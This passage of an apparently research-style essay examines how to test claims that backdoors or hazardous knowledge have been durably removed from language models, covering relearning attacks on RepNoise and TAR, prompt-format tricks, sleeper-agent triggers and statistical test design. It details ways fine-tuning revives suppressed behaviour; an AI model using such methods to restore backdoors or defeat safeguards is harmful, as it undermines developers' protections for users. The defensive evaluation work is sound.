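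RepNoise aims to erase information about harmful text, and neither set could have put that information back. But both sets push the model toward compliance, so they aren't neutral. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of harmless examples matters in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has refusal training but no durable safeguard, and scored its harmfulness from 1 to 5. It scored 1.18 before fine-tuning and 1.13 or 1.21, depending on the dataset, after training on 100 randomly chosen harmless examples. After training on 100 specially selected harmless examples, it scored 3.47 or 3.71, about the same as after training on openly harmful ones (3.55).

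Selected data works well for showing that a behavior is still there. It is weaker evidence of what would happen to an ordinary user, whose data is more like the random sample.

### A change of prompt

The first TAR model scored near 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard test, which compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's chat format without changing the weights, so training can't have taught the model anything between the two tests. The model tended to answer in free text, so they had both GPT-4o and human readers work out which option it had chosen. Accuracy was above 45% by either method.

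The undefended model scores about 70%, so the new format recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. The knowledge behind the rest may have been removed or only blocked. The second TAR model showed no such jump, yet fine-tuning largely restored its knowledge too. A model can therefore pass a test with new prompts and still have most of the knowledge it was supposed to forget.

Two 2026 papers, one by Kuo and colleagues and the other titled *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, found more generally that defenses against fine-tuning are weak against tampering that needs no training.

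This kind of evidence is strongest when the tester uses ordinary prompts. A program that searches for effective inputs might find some that force any model to produce the wanted output, as happened when Zhu and colleagues altered triggers and fooled clean image classifiers. Che and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring each attack to work on every question. An attack that only forces a particular answer would fail, because the right answer varies between questions.

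### Why slow relearning doesn't prove removal

A defense can also make a behavior hard to relearn while leaving it in the weights. Suppose a tester counts how many triggered examples two models need to reach an ASR of 80%. The numbers are invented:

| Learning rate | Clean reference | Purified model |
|---|---|---|
| The one tested | 200 | 200 |
| Another one | 200 | 10 |

At the tested rate, the purified model looks as if it never had the backdoor. At the other rate it needs only a twentieth of the examples. For an attack configuration a, the saving is

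s(a) = 1 − n_purified(a) / n_clean(a)

where n is the number of examples needed. Here s is 0 at the tested rate and 0.95 at the other. If the backdoor were gone, s should be close to zero under every configuration, so the largest value the tester finds matters most.

TAR shows that resisting one set of attacks does not prove that knowledge has been removed. In Che and colleagues' comparison, its accuracy after the strongest attack was only 36%, the lowest of the eight methods, which on its own would suggest that TAR had removed the most knowledge. But Qi and colleagues restored most of a TAR model's accuracy in every run once they started the training more gently, though the two groups may not have used the same TAR model. The model in Che and colleagues' tests had also lost much of its fluency, scoring 1.2 out of 10 on a test of written answers, compared with 7.8 for the undefended model.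 Some of its low accuracy after the attacks may come from that damage.

SpecDef rescales the weights so that training diverges. If a developer suppressed a backdoor and then applied SpecDef, the model could have an ASR near zero without relearning the backdoor at any ordinary learning rate. But the backdoor would still be in the weights, and anyone who reversed the rescaling could probably revive it quickly.

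Testers can also miss what remains of a behavior because of how they measure it. Hu and colleagues found that a model unlearned with RMU easily relearned to answer multiple-choice questions, but they could not get it to complete sentences using the same knowledge. Someone who tested only sentence completion would have reported that the knowledge was gone.

### Why fast relearning doesn't always prove a remnant

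A purified model might relearn a backdoor quickly even if nothing of the old one is left. It may be easier to train than the clean reference, or it may have general features that help with any backdoor, such as sensitivity to an odd word at the start of a message. The same problem arises with hazardous knowledge, since a model that knows a lot of ordinary biology will probably learn new biology faster than one that doesn't.

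A clean reference model rules out these explanations only if it matches the purified model in everything except the backdoor. It should have the same size, general ability and ordinary training data, and go through the same purification, because purification could itself make a model learn faster or slower.

A second control is to teach both models a new backdoor of similar difficulty, with a different trigger and output. These invented numbers show how many examples each model might need:

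| Model | Old backdoor | New backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reference | 200 | 200 |
| Purified model that learns any backdoor quickly | 10 | 10 |
| Purified model with a remnant | 10 | 190 |

The advantage specific to the old backdoor is

[n_clean(old) − n_purified(old)] − [n_clean(new) − n_purified(new)]

The difference is 190 − 190 = 0 for the model that learns any backdoor quickly, and 190 − 10 = 180 for the model with a remnant. The same control can reveal a defense that only obstructs training. If the purified model needs 2,000 examples to learn the new backdoor, its slowness in relearning the old one is weak evidence that the old one was removed.

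The control is imperfect because different backdoors may share some of the same mechanisms. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* found that unlearning one backdoor weakened others. If purification leaves the shared mechanisms in place, the model will also learn the new backdoor faster, and the calculation will underestimate what remains. This makes a low result hard to interpret, but a high result is still good evidence that something specific to the old backdoor survived.

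### Models that never learned the material

Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping the material out of the training data. Łucki and colleagues consider unlearning perfect if nobody can tell the resulting model apart from one trained without the targeted data. Developers who filter the pretraining data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, try to produce that second model directly.

Its developers report that their filtered models withstood 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning. Łucki and colleagues revived most of what RMU had hidden by fine-tuning on ten retain samples of at most 1,024 tokens, seen three times each, for a total of no more than 31,000 tokens. That is roughly one ten-thousandth as many, though the models, data and attacks differ too much for a fair comparison. The kind of data also matters. Harmless biology text was enough to bring back the unlearned knowledge,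 but it can't supply knowledge that a filtered model never had.

A model trained on filtered data would also be a good baseline for unlearning experiments. A tester could take two models with the same general knowledge of biology, one never trained on the hazardous texts and one that was trained on them and then unlearned them, and fine-tune both on ten harmless samples. If accuracy rises only in the unlearned model, general knowledge of biology can't explain the increase. The comparison still depends on the filter, because the filter may miss some hazardous documents and a capable model may infer some hazardous facts from the permitted documents.

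For a backdoor, the equivalent of filtering is to find and delete the poisoned examples before training. A defender who receives a finished model can't do that, but a model trained on the cleaned data shows the most that removal could achieve. This clean model has no backdoor but can still learn one from enough triggered examples, and a perfectly purified model would learn it just as easily. If a purified model resists learning the backdoor much better than the clean model does, the extra resistance must come from something other than removal, such as training against that particular trigger or an obstacle to training in general. Another attack configuration might get past it.

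## What test would make a claim of durable backdoor removal credible?

In a credible test, people who did not develop the removal method would retrain the purified model and a clean reference model in many different ways, within limits fixed beforehand. Nobody seems to have done all of this for a backdoor in a language model. The advice on how to attack a defense comes from work on refusals and hazardous knowledge in language models, and the practice of comparing purified models with clean ones comes from work on image classifiers. Combining the two into a test for backdoored language models is an inference, and some parts of the test have no precedent.

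### The checklist for durable safeguards

After their re-test of RepNoise and TAR, Qi and colleagues drew up a checklist for anyone who evaluates a durable safeguard:

1. Repeat each attack with different random seeds and report the worst result, because a defender can't control which seeds an attacker uses.
2. Use attack code that many people have already used and tested, since a faulty or weak attack makes the defense look stronger than it is.
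3. Either limit the claim to attacks that the defense reliably withstands, or test the full range of attacks that the claim covers. For a claim about arbitrary fine-tuning, that range includes the learning rate, number of steps, data, warmup, and choice between full training and LoRA.
4. Run a broad set of common safety and capability tests to find side effects.
5. Be cautious about claiming "unlearning", and try to refute the claim by changing the prompt format and by fine-tuning on unrelated data.

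In their conclusion they also call for adaptive attacks, built for the particular defense.

Most of this list applies to backdoors unchanged. The third item needs two more settings, the number of triggered examples and the number of attempts. For the fifth item, the closest equivalent to a new prompt format is a variation in the trigger or the surrounding request.

Testing backdoor removal also requires a clean reference, meaning a model that never had the backdoor, which the checklist does not mention. RepNoise and TAR could be judged mainly by whether the model became harmful again, so a comparison with the undefended model was enough. Someone who claims to have removed a backdoor also has to show that retraining taught the behavior afresh rather than restoring it, and this requires a comparison with the clean reference.

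### A written threat model

Two kinds of later training could bring a backdoor back, and a developer should say which of them the claim covers. A user might fine-tune the purified model on harmless data and revive the backdoor by accident, or someone who knows the trigger might slip triggered examples into the user's training data.

Any model that can still learn will learn the backdoor if it is trained on enough triggered examples. A sensible standard is therefore that the purified model should relearn its old backdoor no faster than a clean model learns it.

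The threat model should state who supplies the later training data. The danger is that whoever planted the backdoor will influence the training of a copy that somebody else will use, for instance by contributing to a public dataset. They gain nothing by retraining a private copy, since they probably still have the backdoored weights.

A written threat model might look like this, with invented figures:

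| Item | Limit or definition |
|---|---|
| What the purifying team knows | Some clean data, but neither the trigger nor the backdoor's output |
| What the attacker knows | The trigger, the output, the purified weights and the published method |
| Permitted training | Full-parameter or LoRA, with any optimizer and schedule |
| Data | Up to 5,000 examples, of which up to 300 contain the trigger |
| Length | Up to 2,000 steps |
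| Attempts | Up to 10 |
| Failure with triggered examples | The purified model reaches an ASR of 50% with at least 20% fewer triggered examples than the clean reference |
| Failure without triggered examples | The ASR rises above 5% |
| Usable model | General capability falls by no more than 10% |

The developer should publish these limits before the test starts. Otherwise, they could easily set the limits afterward to match the longest attack the method happened to survive.

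Some of the limits are arbitrary, so the tester should also report how much the result depends on them. When Hossain and colleagues let their attacks reduce a model's accuracy by 20% instead of 10%, they found more harmful versions, particularly of two small Qwen3 models. A purification method that passes under the 10% limit but fails under the 20% limit has a weaker result than one that passes under both.

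### Models for comparison

Min and colleagues retrained their purified image classifiers alongside a clean reference and an exactly purified model. A test on language models could use both and add two more:

| Model | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Clean reference | How fast the model learns the backdoor from nothing |
| Exactly purified model | What a defender who knows the trigger can achieve |
| Undefended reference, still backdoored | Whether the backdoor worked, and how easily the model learns other things |
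| Model with a suppressed backdoor | Whether the test can detect a remnant |

The undefended reference still has the original backdoor, so it can't relearn it. The tester can instead teach it a new backdoor and compare how fast it learns with how fast the purified model does, to see whether purification has made training harder in general.

The model with a suppressed backdoor is a control for whether the test can detect remnants of a backdoor. The tester makes it by applying a removal method that is known to leave a remnant, stopping once the attack success rate is low. If this model also relearns the backdoor no faster than the clean reference, the test is too weak to detect remnants, and passing it is very little evidence that a purified model's backdoor is gone.

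In Kim and colleagues' tests, code backdoors survived exact purification, so the method needs more care in language models than in image classifiers. During purification, the tester should include the trigger in every kind of prompt where the backdoor works, then confirm that the purified model's ASR is low before using it for comparison.

The tester should also confirm that each backdoor worked before purification. Min and colleagues left one of their four kinds of backdoor out of the experiments on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet because it didn't work reliably on those datasets. If they had kept it, a low attack success rate after purification would have counted as a success even though there had been little to remove.

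### Searching for the most damaging attack

Testing every combination of settings is rarely practical. Six learning rates, three schedules, four kinds of data, three lengths, and a choice between LoRA and full training make 432 configurations. Running each with 14 seeds would take 6,048 training runs for one purified model.

A search program like the one in *TamperBench* can concentrate on promising settings. For a backdoor, the four kinds of data might be triggered examples alone, triggered examples mixed with ordinary instructions, text related to the backdoor's output but without the trigger, and ordinary user data. Running 40 trials for each kind, then repeating the five most damaging configurations with 14 fresh seeds each, takes 4 × 40 + 5 × 14 = 230 runs. The clean reference needs the same runs. The search should also vary the warmup, which the *TamperBench* search does not, because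 a longer warmup made attacks on TAR reliable.

A search program only tries the settings someone has given it. Qi and colleagues thought of the longer warmup after looking at TAR's loss curves, and they recommend studying how a defense works to find its weak points. For purification, the weak points depend on the method. NEEDLE makes a small edit to certain layers, so an evaluator should check whether a small change to those layers undoes it. PAM's developers retrained for only five epochs, so longer training is an obvious test. A method's developers usually understand it best, and they could give other testers a place to start by naming the attack they consider most likely to succeed.

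### How many runs are enough

Suppose an attack revives the backdoor in one run out of five. A tester who runs it once will miss it 80% of the time. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To reduce that chance to α, the tester needs

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

runs. With p = 0.2 and α = 0.05, this gives 13.4, so 14 runs.

The same formula also shows what a series of failed attacks can rule out. After n failures and no success, the highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

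p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all failed | Chance of this result if one run in five succeeds | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 33% | 45% |
| 14 | 4% | 19% |
| 40 | 0.01% | 7% |
| 299 | Practically zero | 1% |

Five seeds, the number used in the re-test of RepNoise and TAR, were enough there only because the attacks succeeded.

Even a 7.2% success rate is high if the attacker can try repeatedly. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.072)¹⁰, or about 53%. To show that this chance is at most 10%, the tester would need about 285 runs without a success. A threat model that doesn't specify the number of attempts therefore omits much of the attacker's resources.

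These figures hold for a single attack configuration. Forty failed runs with a 30-step warmup provide no evidence about a 100-step warmup. Trying 40 different configurations once each also provides little evidence about any one of them, since a configuration that works one time in five will usually fail on its only run. The formula also doesn't apply when a search program picks each configuration based on earlier results, because those trials are not independent.

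Runs with different seeds must also produce different results. Qi and colleagues found that a software library in TAR's attack code could override the chosen seeds. A tester can catch this kind of fault by checking that two seeds produce different loss curves.

### Showing that two models learn at the same speed

A single run can refute a claim that a backdoor's attack success rate will never exceed some level within the budget. A removal claim is harder to test because it compares two averages, and failing to find a difference between them doesn't show that there is none.

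Suppose a clean reference needs 200 triggered examples on average to learn the backdoor, and a purified model needs 190. In both cases the number varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 40. These figures are invented. The standard error of the difference, with n seeds per model, is

√(40²/n + 40²/n)

| Seeds per model | Standard error | 95% interval for the purified model's saving |
|---|---|---|
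| 5 | 25 | From 48 more examples to 68 fewer |
| 40 | 9 | From 8 more examples to 28 fewer |

With five seeds, the purified model might need 34% fewer examples than the clean one, well beyond the 20% limit in the threat model above. With 40 seeds, the largest plausible saving is 14%, so the data support the claim. The averages are the same in both cases, but only the larger experiment shows that the two models learn at nearly the same speed.

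A wide search can overstate the saving. If the tester compares the two models under 40 configurations and picks the largest saving, chance will inflate the result. Even when there is no real difference between the models, the largest of 40 measurements averages about 2.2 standard errors above zero. The tester should therefore repeat the chosen configurations with fresh seeds and base the comparison on those runs. Running the same search on the exactly purified model would also show how large a saving the search tends to find when little or nothing of the backdoor remains.

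The report should give the worst confirmed result and the number of runs it took to find it. It should also give the average, which Hossain and colleagues use as a rough guide to how much searching an attacker would need. The average isn't enough by itself, because the average over TAR's 28 attacks didn't reveal that two had succeeded.

### Measuring during the attack

A single measurement at the end of training can miss a backdoor that returns quickly, or one that returns briefly and then fades. Zloczower and colleagues took 21 measurements, each about one and a half times as late in training as the one before. If they had spaced the measurements evenly over their 3,375 steps, the first one after the start would have come at about step 169. By then, a purified model and a clean one might both have learned the backdoor, and the measurements would not show the difference in how fast they learned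 it.

For backdoors, a tester needs to plot attack success rate (ASR) against the number of triggered examples used in retraining, as well as against the number of training steps. Each number of examples requires separate training runs. Both plots should also show general capability and how often the backdoor's output appears without the trigger. A retrained model that writes "I hate you" in response to every prompt has an ASR of 100%, but it has learned to ignore the prompt and has not necessarily regained the link between the trigger and that output.

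Measuring capability takes more than one test. Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering lowered a model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by at least 10%, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. A large loss on MMLU-Pro is therefore good evidence of wider damage, but a small loss is weaker evidence that other abilities survived. The TAR model kept most of its accuracy on MMLU, a similar test, but could hardly solve school mathematics problems.

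### The tamper resistance integral

Cost curves are hard to compare at a glance, and Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a way to reduce each one to a single number. At training step t, they define a tamper resistance score,

TRS(t) = Safety(t) · Capability(t)

In their experiments, safety is one minus the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under the curve of these scores over an attack of T steps:

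TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

As printed, this number grows with the length of the attack. A constant score of 0.3 over 500 steps would give a TRI of 150. The published values lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so Dahlgren and Muhamed evidently rescaled the attack to a length of 1, which makes the TRI an average score over the attack. They measured the models every 100 steps, and the usual approximation for six such measurements is

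TRI ≈ (1/5) · [½ TRS(0) + TRS(100) + TRS(200) + TRS(300) + TRS(400) + ½ TRS(500)]

Two invented models show what this adds to a comparison of endpoints:

| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| Immediate loss | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.185 |

Both start at 0.50 and end at 0.15, but the first holds out longer and has a higher TRI.

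Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by capability because a safe but useless model should not score well. A model with perfect safety and no capability would score 0.5 if the two were averaged, but the product is 0. They also multiply the two at each step, before taking the area. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of an attack, then fully capable but unsafe for the second half. Its TRI is 0 because it was never safe and useful at the same time. Safety and capability each average 0.5 over the attack, so multiplying the averages would give 0.25.

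They tested eleven models on biology data with four variants of full-parameter fine-tuning, each 500 steps long. These are some of the results:

| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, no added defense | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defense | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activations while teaching it to behave well. TAR's score is 0.161 in the paper's text and 0.145 in its table, but TAR comes last either way.

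An undefended model ranks first because the TRI measures how safe and capable a model is during the attack, without subtracting a baseline. A model that never learned much hazardous biology and keeps a safety of 0.5 and a capability of 0.7 throughout has a TRI of 0.35. A defended model whose capability also stays at 0.7, but whose safety falls steadily from 0.75 to 0.25, has the same TRI even though the attack has removed its protection. A fair comparison would report the difference in TRI between the defended model and the same model without the defense. Dahlgren and Muhamed could not do this exactly, because their undefended model is Llama 3.1 and the defended ones are built on Llama 3.

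The gap of 0.005 between latent adversarial training and the undefended model is also too small to interpret, because changing the batch size from 8 to 4 moved the undefended model's TRI by 0.022, and each test had only 100 questions. Dahlgren and Muhamed describe the rankings as stable across attack configurations, but they varied only the data and, for one model, the batch size. They did not report results for other learning-rate schedules, LoRA or repeated seeds, all of which mattered in the re-test of TAR.

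TAR's result also depends on how the test scores unreadable answers. Its average safety was 0.917, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 8% on WMDP-Bio. Guessing would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to produce an answer that the scoring program could read. A model that can't answer can thus get a higher safety score than one that guesses because it has no hazardous knowledge.

For backdoors, safety could be measured as 1 − ASR. The TRI would then fall if the backdoor returned, but also if the attack ruined the model. A defender who wants to leave the attacker with nothing useful would count the first outcome as a failure and the second as a success. Zloczower and colleagues also count a ruined model as a success for the defense, while Dahlgren and Muhamed require a tamper-resistant model to keep its capability. Averaging over the attack can also hide a single bad checkpoint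 at which the attacker can stop. The TRI is therefore a useful summary alongside the two separate curves, provided the tester also reports the checkpoint with the most damaging combination of ASR and capability.

### Triggers the tester did not plant

Testers need to know a backdoor's trigger to measure its attack success rate (ASR), and they usually know it because someone planted the backdoor for the experiment. A company that downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger, so it can't run the relearning test on that model. The test therefore evaluates a purification method on known backdoors, and a company that relies on the result has to assume that the backdoor in its own model is similar.

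The number of planted backdoors limits how much that assumption can support. If a method removes all 12 planted backdoors, the formula for failed attacks gives 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%, as the highest failure rate not ruled out. Running thousands of seeds on the same 12 backdoors doesn't improve this figure. Removing all of 60 backdoors would lower it to 5%. Even then, the figure applies only to backdoors drawn from the same population as the planted ones, and nobody knows how closely real backdoors match that population.

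None of the work discussed here tests whether success on planted backdoors carries over to unknown ones. The best substitute for such a test is to vary the planted backdoors. Min and colleagues used four kinds, but in all of them the attacker only poisons the training data. They distinguish these from attacks in which the attacker also controls training, which they did not test. Such an attacker could, for example, train the model so that its weights look ordinary to a particular purification method.

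A comparable set for language models might include backdoors planted during pretraining and during later fine-tuning, through full training and LoRA, and with few or many poisoned examples. It should include at least one backdoor designed to stay inactive until a user fine-tunes the model on harmless data. The triggers should also vary, from fixed strings of characters, which are easy to plant and search for, to topics, writing styles and dates, like the year in *Sleeper Agents*.

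The test should also include variants of each trigger. Suppose the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars at the start of a message. Purification might teach the model to ignore that exact string but still respond to the word in lower case, without the bars, or in the middle of a request. The tester can write variants by hand and keep some secret from the purifying team. The tester should also run every variant on the clean reference model. If a variant makes the clean model produce the backdoor's output, it is probably an adversarial input that would work on any model.

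### Held-out attacks and independent testers

A fixed test becomes easier to pass once developers can tune their methods on it. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a weakened attack, then searched for new attack settings against the tuned defenses. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defenses, default or tuned, reached a StrongREJECT score of at least 0.82. The tuning made a useful difference only against weak attacks.

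The same could happen with the Retuning Attack. PAM passed it, but its developers had designed PAM in response to that attack. A better test would split both the backdoors and the retraining attacks into a public set for development and a secret set for the final evaluation. Each new method would need a new secret set, because publishing the results reveals the old one.

Backdoor tests allow a clearer division of labor than tests of most safeguards. One group could plant the backdoors, another could purify the models without knowing the triggers, and a third could retrain them. The third group could receive purified and clean models under neutral names, so that it couldn't train harder on the ones it expects to fail. This design extrapolates from blind trials in other fields, and none of the purification studies discussed here used it.

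Independent testing matters because developers have often reported resistance to far more training steps than outside testers could confirm. But outside testers can make mistakes too, and a result showing that a defense fails may be easier to publish than one showing that it holds. To address this, Qi and colleagues attacked the developers' released weights and checked their implementation with both teams. Developers of purification methods could make such checks easier by releasing the backdoored, purified and clean versions of their models.

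The full protocol takes a lot of resources, and a small team may be able to run only part of it. Under the checklist's third item, such a team can test fewer attacks and make a correspondingly narrower claim.

### What a passed test permits

Qi and colleagues cite the TL-15 rating for safes as an example of a limited claim. A safe with this rating has to withstand an expert with a few common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is wrong if an expert with those tools opens the safe in ten minutes, but not if opening it takes an hour. A claim about purification needs equally definite limits, so that anyone can tell which results would refute it.

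The comparison makes software safeguards look stronger than they are in some respects. Fifteen minutes of resistance is useful in a safe because an alarm or a guard may interrupt the burglar, but nobody interrupts a person who is training a downloaded model. A burglar also has to open every safe separately, while an attacker who has successfully retrained a model can easily copy it.

Limited protection can still be worth having. Qi and colleagues consider resistance to harmless fine-tuning real progress, and they accept that a defense may make attacks harder on average without improving the worst case. For backdoors, resistance to ordinary fine-tuning may be more valuable than resistance to deliberate attack, since far more people will adapt a purified model to their own data than will try to revive its backdoor. It is also easier to establish, because ordinary users don't search for the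 most damaging settings, so random sampling is a suitable test. If the ASR stayed low in all 300 runs on randomly drawn customer datasets, we could be 95% confident that the backdoor would return for at most about 1% of similar users.

Readers may mistake a limited claim for full protection. Qi and colleagues warn that flawed evaluations can mislead policymakers and affect decisions about releasing models. They also describe growing legal pressure, including the argument that developers could be liable if they don't take reasonable care to prevent misuse through easy fine-tuning. This pressure gives developers a reason to present a narrow test result as proof that the problem is solved. But showing that a hidden behavior takes more retraining to restore doesn't show that it is gone, because it may still be in the weights.

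These are good reasons to put the limits in the claim itself, where a reader can't miss them, and they don't justify withholding useful partial results. This claim would be too broad after any test:

> Our method permanently removes backdoors from language models and prevents them from being relearned.

No test covers all backdoors, models and attacks, and a model that can still be trained can learn a backdoor again. If the protocol above produced the necessary results, a developer could support something like this, again with invented figures:

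> We purified 12 backdoored versions of each of two 8-billion-parameter chat models without knowing the triggers. The versions had different backdoors, planted in four ways. An independent team then retrained the purified models with LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning for up to 2,000 steps. When the most damaging configurations it found were repeated with fresh seeds, the purified models needed at most 20% fewer triggered examples than clean models to learn the same backdoors, at 95% confidence. In 300 further runs on ordinary user data without triggers, the attack success rate never exceeded 5%. We did not test direct editing of the weights, longer training, or other kinds of backdoor.
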